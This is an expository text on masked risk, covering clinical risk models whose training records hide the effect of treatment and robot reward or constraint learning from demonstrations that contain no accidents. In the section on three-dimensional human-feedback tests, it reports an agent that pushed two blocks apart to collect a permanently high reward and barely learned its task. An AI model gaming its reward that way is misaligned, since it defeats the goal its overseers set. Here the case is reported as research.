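If clinicians treat every patient, there are no untreated patients to reweight or to fit an outcome model to, so the records alone are not enough to estimate the risk that treatment masks.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, advise considering only treatment strategies that a sufficiently large group of patients followed. Their example, which meets this condition, uses the records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. They estimated each person's risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Donor livers are scarce, so many patients who would have benefited had to wait, and their records provide evidence about untreated risk that a hospital with enough livers for everyone would lack.

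The alternative is to use outside evidence. Suppose doctors treat everyone in group A and 8% die. If a trial elsewhere found that the treatment cuts the risk of death by 73%, the untreated risk is 8% divided by 0.27, or about 30%. This estimate is sensitive to the trial's figure. A 60% cut would imply an untreated risk of 20%, and an 80% cut would imply 40%.

### Shortcuts that mislead

Many published models include treatment as an input, but switching that input from "yes" to "no" can give a misleading estimate of a patient's untreated risk. Van Geloven and colleagues try this with PREDICT, a heart-risk score from New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medicine, the score gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the medicine entry to "no" lowers it to 11%, as though stopping the medicine would protect her. The more likely explanation is that people on the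 medicine have a history of high blood pressure, which the score leaves out.

Training only on untreated people would not help her either, because they are healthier on the whole and the estimate would again be around 11%. Models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, are often trained only on treated people. In a review that van Geloven and colleagues cite, all 58 studies of prognosis on ECMO included only patients who had received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. The models from those 11 studies provide little information about patients whom doctors would not have chosen for ECMO.

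A model can also mislead because of the patients it is fitted to or the other inputs it uses. Several models of people with heart disease link obesity to a lower risk of death. One possible reason is that heart disease in thinner people more often has some other, more dangerous cause, which gaining weight would not remove. A model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to records of more than 17 million British adults, gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably in part because its inputs also included the lung diseases that smoking causes. Its developers warned against interpreting it causally, but the result nearly led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

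A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk under current care, which is why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data. Van Geloven and colleagues see the same weakness in QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whom to offer statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drug. A person may get a low score because similar people started statins a few years later, which lowered their risk.

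### How much the correction changes for statins

In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) measured how much accounting for later statin use changes predicted risk. They used the records of 1,678,727 people in England who had no heart disease and took no statins at the start. Over a median of 8.9 years, about 14% began taking them. The researchers compared a model that did not account for this with one that predicted the risk without statins. For the second model, they assumed that starting a statin cut a person's risk by 25%, a figure from trials.

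The average ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for 65-year-old men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of that age. British guidelines recommended statins from a risk of 10%, so the practical effect depends on how many more people crossed that threshold. These results can be compared with Sperrin and colleagues' 2018 study, which used reweighting on 2,974,812 patients from the same British database.

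| | Above 10%, ordinary model | Above 10%, risk without statins |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, men | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, women | 33.5% | 34.8% |
| Sperrin and colleagues, both sexes | 22.6% | 26.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction had little effect on treatment decisions, which is consistent with the masked-risk formula. A 25% cut from 18.5% is 4.6 points, so a gap of 1.2 points is about right if a quarter of the men were on statins. The correction was largest for people in their sixties, most of whom already had a risk above 10%. The conclusion does not carry over to a group in which 95% of patients get a treatment that removes nearly three-quarters of the risk.

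The larger shift in the 2018 study is harder to interpret. Statins can hardly explain all of it, because fewer than 6% of the patients started them and the model estimated that they cut the odds of heart disease by only about 10%. Much of the shift may come from the reweighted model's correction for patients who left the database early, which the ordinary model did not make. Patients who stopped taking their tablets would have lowered the estimate of the benefit, but such a low estimate also makes exchangeability look doubtful. The variables that Sperrin and colleagues list do not include cholesterol or smoking, which both influence who gets a statin and who has a heart attack.

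Borrowing the effect from trials avoids that problem but creates others. Xu and colleagues had to assume the same 25% effect for everyone, however long they took the drug. *Making predictions under interventions* (2024) compares several sources for such effects in the New Zealand data. Lowering blood pressure reduced the median risk from 4.9% to between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on the causal estimate. The choice mattered less for smokers, whose median risk fell from 3.9% to 2.8% after quitting by a causal method and to 2.5% by a non-causal one.

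Repeat visits can also lead a model to count a drug's benefit twice. A patient with a systolic pressure of 140 starts medication, and at her next check-up it is 130. If the model uses the new reading and also subtracts the drug's effect as estimated in trials, it includes the same benefit twice. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, solve this by continuing to enter 140, the last value before treatment. With this method, their estimates for 4 million British patients became consistent between visits. The method assumes that her blood pressure would have stayed at 140 without treatment, which becomes less plausible as she ages.

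### Testing a prediction of untreated risk

The wrong model scores better on an ordinary test set, as the two-group example showed, but reweighting can correct the test as well. Boyer and colleagues simulated a population in which about half the people got treatment, and tried to predict outcomes if nobody did. On the ordinary test data, the average error was 2.9 for the ordinary model and 5.5 for the reweighted one. When they reweighted the test data too, the errors were 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the reweighted one, which matched the true errors.

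Boyer and colleagues also used real data, from a study of 4,149 Americans, to build a model of heart risk without statins. They estimated its error as 0.099 by reweighting, 0.085 by outcome modelling and 0.087 by a combination of the two, which needs only one of its two underlying models to be right. The three estimates should have agreed, so Boyer and colleagues infer that at least one of the underlying models was wrong. Under all three methods, the tailored model still had a lower estimated error than the ordinary one, by between 1% and 9%, and the ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins.

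### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

A hospital that skips these steps and only monitors how well an ordinary model performs could be falsely reassured. This would have happened at the cancer centre described earlier, which withdrew radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours.

In an invented example, a centre treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. If the centre stops treating the second group, 70 of the first group still survive but only 30 of the second do. The 20 extra deaths raise the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.70.

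Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not just a contrived case. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature, which divides patients into two groups, at a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted value is above some threshold. If the model predicts survival and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however accurate the model was beforehand. Whether patients are worse off depends instead on whether the new rule takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one.

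Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a change in AUC shows whether that group moved away from the other or towards it. What that means for patients depends on the old policy and the new rule:

| Before the model | The model's rule | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Treat those with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Treat those with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
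| Everyone treated | Treat those at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Treat those at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

A new preventive treatment usually fits the last row. If it works, high-risk patients fare more like everyone else and become harder to distinguish by outcome, so the model's AUC drops. A hospital that then withdrew the model for poor performance would lose a useful tool.

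In numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. However, the proof covers a simple setting, and few hospitals have treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend the table as a routine way to monitor new models. Harm can also show up as a lower AUC. In the two-group hospital, where doctors had treated some patients in both groups, the AUC would fall from 0.52 to 0.30.

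### Retraining on data the model has changed

When a model's AUC falls, the usual response is to retrain it on recent patients, whose outcomes depend on what the previous model recommended. Suppose the two-group hospital retrains its model every year on the previous year's records without accounting for treatment, and always treats the group with the higher predicted risk.

| Training data | Predicted risk, A | Predicted risk, B | Group treated next | Bad outcomes per 2,000 patients |
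|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original care | 9.1% | 10.8% | B | 360 |
| First year | 30% | 6% | A | 200 |
| Second year | 8% | 12% | B | 360 |

The third year repeats the first, and the hospital keeps switching between the groups. Each model correctly describes the previous year but is wrong about the year in which doctors use it. Real swings would be milder, since developers often mix old data with new and doctors overrule recommendations. If the hospital recorded who got treatment, it could work out all four potential risks from the first two years, though the first year would still have 161 more bad outcomes than under the original care.

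The same process can happen slowly across a whole country. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (2020) considers the falling rate of heart disease in England. If wider use of statins caused part of the fall, updating a risk score to match the new rate would lower everyone's predicted risk. Many people whose untreated risk is above 10% would then no longer qualify for statins.

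### Trials and quasi-experiments

A randomised trial supplies the missing evidence directly because chance decides who gets treatment, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Van Geloven and colleagues regard trials as the only setting in which purely predictive methods may give a patient's risk both with and without treatment. But trials often have narrow entry criteria and few patients, and if participants stop taking a long-term treatment, the analyst needs causal methods again.

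The ethical limit matters more here because doctors can justify assigning treatment at random when they are unsure whether it helps, but the risk that treatment masks is largest where they are most certain it does. A trial that randomly assigned some severely ill pneumonia patients to be sent home would measure their risk very well, but the Pittsburgh team was right to rule it out.

In a cluster trial, researchers randomise which doctors see the model's predictions, instead of which patients get treated, and then compare the outcomes of patients whose doctors had access with those whose doctors did not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether deployment is safe. It is easier to defend ethically than randomising treatment, since every doctor remains free to treat. It also avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison, that other things may have changed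 in the meantime. But the trial measures the effect of using the model, and whether that effect is good or bad, it does not show what the patients' risk would have been without treatment.

A hospital that refers every patient at or above a fixed threshold, such as a risk score of 10%, to a prevention programme can estimate the effect of referral without randomising anyone. Patients at 10.1% and 9.9% are nearly alike except for the referral, so the hospital can compare their outcomes. This is called a regression discontinuity design. It fails if earlier patients' results keep changing the model or the threshold, because one person's treatment then affects another's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating the score each patient would have had under the other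 versions in use. In one simulation, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18% to keep referrals within capacity. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7.

These results come from simulated patients, and the design works only if doctors follow the rule strictly. It also estimates the risk without treatment only near the threshold. Patients like those with severe pneumonia should be far above any sensible threshold, where the hospital still has no untreated patients to compare them with.

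### When ordinary prediction is enough

An intensive-care unit planning next month's beds will not change anyone's treatment, so it needs to know how many patients will deteriorate despite its usual care. If it used a model of untreated risk, it would prepare for emergencies that its own staff will prevent. In the American heart data, the ordinary model was slightly better at predicting what happened, with an error of 0.069 against 0.072 for the tailored one. The ordinary model also doesn't require the developer to list every reason a doctor might have had for prescribing a statin.

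The developer has to say what "current care" was, which van Geloven and colleagues find is often unclear. A heart-risk score built on patients from 2004 to 2017 depends on the prescribing habits of those years, including prescriptions written long after the prediction, and it will become less accurate as those habits change.

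## Reward models learned from people who avoid accidents

A hospital's records show whether each patient died, so an analyst estimating untreated risk at least knows which outcome to count as bad. A robot that learns by watching people usually has no such label. It must infer what they wanted and what they were trying to avoid from recordings of what they did, and the recordings don't show the outcomes they successfully avoided.

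### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue.

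Reward models are attractive mainly because people's goals carry over to new places better than their habits do. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that copies a driver's actions and fails at an intersection the driver never visited. A robot that had learned the driver's goal could work out what to do there.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero in every state explains any expert perfectly, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it chooses among the remaining rewards by convention and adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

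The ambiguity matters most for accidents. Suppose a detour around a cliff adds 6 steps to a hiker's walk, and the direct path carries a 5% chance of a fall. If a fall is as bad as *L* steps, she takes the detour whenever 0.05 × *L* is more than 6, or *L* is above 120. Her tracks would be the same whether *L* were 121 or a million. A robot that settles on 121 will behave as she does at this cliff. At another cliff, where the risk is the same but the detour adds 20 steps, it will take the direct path.

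Watching her in more places helps. If she takes the direct path where the chance of a fall is only 0.1%, then *L* must be below 6,000. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs of a general version of this idea. For an expert who chooses better actions more often but not always, demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if the effects of actions differ enough between them. But demonstrations are expensive, and for a serious hazard the informative environments are those where the expert thinks a small risk is worth taking.

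### Ten thousand safe runs across a grid

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* describes an 8-by-8 grid in which the learned reward treated unsafe squares much like their neighbours. An agent walks from the upper-left corner to the lower-right, with a 20% chance of moving at random at each step. The learning algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of four known features, each measuring closeness to one of the two best or two worst squares.

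For any policy, the algorithm can add up the features that the agent would experience, counting later steps slightly less. It looks for feature weights under which the expert's totals score higher than those of every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when a policy's totals match the expert's within a set tolerance.

The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations entered one. A random sample of that size would have included roughly 2,460 unsafe runs, so the researchers presumably kept only the safe ones. The policy learned from them had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe square, more than three times the expert's.

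The tolerance may be partly to blame. It was 10 in the paper's experiments, where a feature that stayed at its maximum forever would add up to 100. Four steps across an unsafe patch could change the totals by at most 8, so a policy that takes this shortcut can still count as a match. The totals come mostly from the long stay at the goal, so a brief disaster changes them little.

### Adding the missing failures by hand

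The proposed repair supplies the failures that the demonstrations lack:

1. A person writes down a safety requirement, such as "the chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps is at most 20%".
2. A program called a model checker calculates this chance for each policy the algorithm learns.
3. If the policy fails, another program lists routes into the unsafe squares whose combined probability exceeds the limit. This list is the counterexample.
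4. The algorithm chooses new weights that favour the expert over earlier policies, and safe policies over the counterexamples. After each failure it gives more importance to the counterexamples.

The repaired policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe square when the limit was 20%, and a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%. Both are lower than the expert's risk. The algorithm always has a safe policy to return because it starts from one already known to be safe, such as never leaving the first square.

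A second experiment shows the downside of the extra safety. The task is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for 200 steps. When the cart is far from the centre, the pole must not tilt more than 20 degrees towards that side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe.

| Policy | Chance of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Repaired, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
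| Repaired, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy simply lets the pole fall before the cart has gone anywhere.

The repair needs a model of how actions change the state, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that model. It also needs someone who can say which states are unsafe, which is easy for a cliff but much harder for hazards that experts avoid and can't describe.

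In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) propose that demonstrators supply examples of near-danger, such as a car very close to an obstacle, instead of real accidents, which could hurt someone. A neural network learns to give safe states a positive score and near-danger states a negative one. Training then penalises the policy for actions that bring the score down too fast.

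In simulation, this reduced the collision rate from 0.58 to 0.49 for a racing car among 8 obstacles, from 1.00 to 0.80 among 16, and from 0.61 to 0.31 for a drone. The drone's results varied so widely that the size of its improvement is uncertain. In these tests, a program generated the 1,024 near-danger states using a distance threshold, so it is still unknown whether people would choose equally useful ones.

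### Care as a measure of severity

People who never have an accident still show that they fear one by slowing down, watching their feet and holding the rail. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this behaviour as evidence. They are concerned with robots working close to people, where it may be impossible to write down a reward that covers every possible injury. For example, an agent walking beside a cliff might choose both a direction and a level of carefulness, *c*. It moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−*c*), which is 50% at *c* = 1, 87.5% at *c* = 3 and 99.9% at *c* = 10. Each extra unit of care carries the same penalty.

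A short calculation shows how the chosen level of care reveals the severity of an accident. Let *k* be the cost of one unit of care, *q* the chance that a slip causes an accident, and *L* the loss if it does. A slip has probability 2^(−*c*), so a sensible person minimises

total cost = *k*·*c* + 2^(−*c*)·*q*·*L*

More care raises the first term and lowers the second. The best level is where the two changes balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

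*k* − ln 2 · 2^(−*c*)·*q*·*L* = 0

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = log2(*q*·*L*·ln 2 / *k*)

Doubling the loss therefore adds one unit of care. The table shows three hazards for a person with *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.25.

| Loss (*L*) | Best level of care (*c*) | Accidents per 10,000 moves | Average accident loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 144 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 14 | 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

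The last column is always *k*/ln 2, whatever the loss, because someone who takes the right amount of care makes an accident rarer in exact proportion to how bad it would be. An analyst who looked only at average losses would rate the three hazards as equal, and would have to look at the level of care to tell them apart.

The level of care *c* depends on the logarithm of the loss, so inferring the loss from *c* gives only a rough estimate. An error of one unit in *c* changes the inferred loss by a factor of two, and an error of three units changes it by a factor of eight. That is probably accurate enough to tell a bruise from a death. Small losses are harder to compare with one another, because taking no care is the best choice for any loss where *q*·*L*·ln 2 is less than *k*.

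### When care misleads

The formula assumes that people adjust their care to the danger, judge the danger correctly and show their care in a way a robot can record. The first assumption fails when people act out of habit. A driver who checks her mirrors as often on an empty road as on a busy one gives no information about which road is more dangerous.

People's mistaken beliefs cause the robot to overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. If someone thinks a harmless spider is deadly and handles it very carefully, the robot will learn that the spider is dangerous. Someone who walks casually across thin ice hidden under snow causes a worse error, because the robot learns that the ice is safe. Care also depends on the product of *q* and *L*, so unless the robot knows how often slips cause accidents, it can't tell a likely nuisance from an unlikely catastrophe. A person in a hurry,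 who finds care twice as burdensome, will show one unit less of it, as though the loss were half as large.

Recordings of careful people don't always show the care they took. A climber may have checked the forecast and tested her rope before the recording started, so a robot learning from it has only a relaxed climb to learn from. Highly skilled people may be the worst teachers of caution, because they can be careful with little visible effort.

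Telling people that they are teaching might help. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people act differently when demonstrating a task than when just doing it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning benefits from the demonstrations. A hiker who knows that a robot is learning from her might stay conspicuously far from the edge, but she could not reveal a danger she was unaware of.

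Timing is another possible signal, but its meaning depends on the situation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on psychological evidence that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models a person comparing two responses to a prompt as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold, at a rate equal to the difference in reward plus random noise. In this model, a person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices if the difference is 10, and about once in 485 million if it is 20. No realistic set of choices could distinguish these two cases, but the average decision time in the second is half that in the first.

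Response times can reveal how strong a preference is when choices no longer do. In quick comparisons, a slow choice suggests a weak preference, but near a cliff people slow down because the stakes are high. An algorithm that applied the same rule to a hiker inching along a ledge would conclude that she hardly cared whether she fell. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses response times to estimate preference strength, cautions that the relationship is complex.

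### Asking people about hypothetical accidents

People can often recognise an accident without having had one, so another approach is to ask them to judge hypothetical behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called ReQueST. It uses a simulator to generate short sequences of behaviour, which a person labels as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and a planner uses it to choose actions in the real environment.

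The method doesn't pick the sequences at random. It searches for four kinds:

- Sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there is likely to change the model.
- Sequences with a high predicted reward, in case the model has mistaken something bad or pointless for something good.
- Sequences with a low predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behaviour that would otherwise be rare.
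- Sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled.

In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional map without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, in the final test. A program with access to the true labels stood in for the person. After training, the reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. In two baselines, the program labelled only states that the agent had reached in training. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

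The first reward model made the same kind of error as the straight-line value function on the hikers' headland. The initial demonstrations ran up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The search for high predicted rewards found this region, and the labels corrected the error before the agent went there.

ReQueST lost its advantage when the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, where it did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. It still beat them in a car-racing game, even though the starting conditions never changed. Leaving out the low-reward sequences hurt performance most there, because they supplied most of the examples of a car leaving the road.

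### A test with human judges in three dimensions

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the programmed labels with human ones and the flat map with a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

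Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena by keyboard, with instructions not to fall off. A neural network trained on their 15,000 runs to predict the next video frames from the agent's actions served as the simulator. A person then spent about 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first round used random clips. For the second, the researchers chose clips using only high and low predicted rewards.

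The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents in training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes.

This count of contractors' mistakes probably leaves out some accidents. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, and the count would not include any falls in those tests. They acknowledge that developers could not tune a system this way in the real world. Their simulator was also not accurate enough to check the finished agent's safety in simulation alone.

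In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward the agent received, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and it barely learned the task. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though its agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

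### What the simulator needs to have seen

ReQueST moves the problem of missing accidents from the reward model to the simulator. A person can judge a fall only if the simulator can show one, or at least show the agent about to fall. A simulator that learned from careful people may be unable to do either.

A simulator trained on the hikers' tracks, which all stay at least 3 metres from the edge, may show a walk off the cliff as a safe walk across more grass. The person labelling it sees no harm and marks it neutral, or even good, since it is the shortest way to the hut. The reward model is then trained on human approval of walking off a cliff. Its copies also give similar rewards in that region, so a method that selects queries by disagreement stops selecting any there. Driving simulators trained on safe drives can have a similar problem with collisions.

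Reddy and colleagues' results do not test this possibility, because other sources supplied the missing states. On the two-dimensional map, the programmers wrote the rules of movement themselves and did not limit how unrealistic a hypothetical could be. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, including inside the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that a version restricted to realistic movement should fail.

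For car racing, the researchers trained a simulator on random driving, which would be dangerous to collect with a real car. A third experiment, on handwritten digits, started with labels for 5 to 9 and tested the classifier on 0 to 4, but the image generator had already trained on all ten digits. The researchers disclose these choices and suggest training on safe expert demonstrations instead, which would remove the danger of collecting data but might also remove the examples that made the method work.

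Rahtz and colleagues come closer to a real test. They discarded every run in which a contractor had an accident, retrained the simulator, collected new human feedback on its clips and retrained the reward model. The agent's safety hardly changed, even though the simulator's new training data contained no falls.

The instructions probably explain this result. The contractors were told to explore as thoroughly as possible, including the edges, so even their accident-free runs contained many close views of the drop. The person drawing the curves was told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close. The reward model could therefore learn to penalize going too close to the edge without seeing any falls. The hikers, by contrast, never went near enough to the cliff for a simulator to learn what it looks like.

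Some accidents happen without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safely held to broken in an instant. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that what the simulator learns carries over to porcelain ones.

The instructions also told people to draw a score of zero, which is neutral, if a clip became too blurred or distorted to follow. A simulator is most likely to produce such clips in situations that its training data rarely covers, so those situations could end up with a neutral reward. It would be safer to leave these frames unlabelled or to treat them as a reason for caution.

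### Learning from the options that experts declined

*Inverse constraint learning* instead treats the expert's detour as evidence. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that the algorithm is given the reward for the task and tries to infer the rule the expert was obeying. If the hikers wanted to reach the hut quickly and still went the long way round, some rule must have kept them off the short way.

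*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies this reasoning using only safe demonstrations. The method first trains a simulator on the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the actions in a short stretch of expert behaviour and simulates the result. If the altered version earns more reward than the expert's own actions, counting the estimated value of where it ends up, the method marks it as probably forbidden. A neural network learns the forbidden region from these examples.

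The inference is provably correct under ideal conditions. Suppose the simulator and the values are exact, and the expert did as well as anyone could without breaking the rule. Any altered version of the expert's behavior that earns more must then break the rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have done better without breaking it.

This method can tolerate a simulator error that would ruin a hypothetical query. If the simulator shows the hiker walking over thin air and reaching the hut early, she gets a high reward for a route that no real hiker took, so the method infers that the route is forbidden. The same logic can expose masked risk. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian loses time, so the method would infer that driving on is not allowed, even if the simulator wrongly showed the pedestrian unhurt without braking.

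In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for the main existing method, which also had data from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated robot tasks, Zhang's method reduced unsafe steps by 34.6% to 96.8%. In the best case, a four-legged robot went from 87.5 unsafe steps per thousand to 2.8, with about 10% less reward. Agents in the mazes still spent 4% to 9% of their time in unsafe areas. A planner with the true map spent up to 6% there, because its steering cut across corners.

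The method requires the task reward as an input, and it assumes that experts take detours only to avoid something forbidden. If the hikers went the long way for the view, it would wrongly treat the short way as forbidden. A related version, which estimates only the position of a known type of boundary, placed one at −2.05 instead of −3.0, which ruled out some safe ground. The demonstrations in that task fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well than those in the other tasks. This kind of error makes a robot too cautious, which is usually better than letting it enter dangerous areas.

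*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm that pushes the value of an action in an unfamiliar state down to at most the value of a nearby demonstrated one, without trying to find the boundary. On the headland, this would cap the cliff edge at about −26, the value at 3 metres, so the robot would no longer have an incentive to go closer. The aim is to avoid unsafe shortcuts without refusing every action that the expert didn't demonstrate. However, the agent learns partly by acting in the environment, so it may have accidents in training that a method using only recorded data would not.

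*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit states and take actions about as often as the expert does, without inferring costs. This method doesn't require anyone to specify the danger, but it gives a robot little guidance if a gust of wind pushes it towards the edge.

None of these three methods estimates how bad an accident would be. This matters only when there is no safe option. A driver who has to choose between hitting a kerb and hitting a cyclist will break a rule either way, and records of drivers who avoided both may not show which is worse. Comparing how fast those drivers went near cyclists and near kerbs would give some indication.

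## Driving policies trained only on good driving

Behaviour cloning trains a self-driving system to copy a driver's actions directly, without a reward model. This gives some protection against masked risk. If the driver braked for every pedestrian who stepped out, the policy will brake too. The main weakness is unvisited states, because no copy is perfect and small mistakes take the car into situations the driver was never in.

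### A road follower whose teacher stayed in the middle

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes its network, which had only five hidden units and turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering direction. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to match the driver's steering.

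A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the network would have had no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as though the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. To work out a new steering direction for each new image, Pomerleau assumed that the van should head for the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. If that point were 10 metres ahead on a straight road, a van one metre too far to the right would have to aim about 6 degrees to the left.

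The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data. The driver does not have to do anything extra. However, the transformation that shows how the road would look from a metre to the side assumes flat ground, so it would distort anything standing on the road, such as another car.

The altered images also didn't cover some situations. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

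### How small errors compound

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), showed how badly such errors can accumulate. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of the steps it takes while on course, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If it never recovers from a mistake, its chance of being off course at step *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*. Adding these chances over the whole drive gives

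expected steps off course = 100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 62.8 ≈ 37

A policy that corrects each mistake after one step spends only about 1 step off course. Both policies would score 99% when tested on the expert's own driving.

For the general case, let *T* be the number of steps and *ε* the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in a state the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, then

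policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + *T*²*ε*

This bound assumes nothing about recovery, so it allows for a mistake that ruins every remaining step. With *ε* at 1% and *T* at 100, it permits an extra cost of 100, which is already the maximum possible, so the bound is no help. With *ε* at 0.1%, it permits 10 for a 100-step drive and 40 for a 200-step drive. A policy that never recovers would spend about 4.9 steps off course in the shorter drive and 18.8 in the longer one, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off course.

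A better bound is possible when mistakes are easy to put right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it as

policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + *uTε*

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If she can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 1, the extra cost in the first example is at most 1. But *ε* is now the error rate in the states the *policy* visits, and behaviour cloning has training data from those states only if the expert visited them too.

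Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, but a steering angle is almost always slightly wrong, and these small errors can compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially in continuous control, even in a simple, smooth system.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

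Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data where the policy actually goes:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to imitate her.
2. The policy drives, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those states.
4. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

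After enough rounds, at least one of the policies meets the *uTε* bound to within a small constant. Here, *ε* is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states collected.

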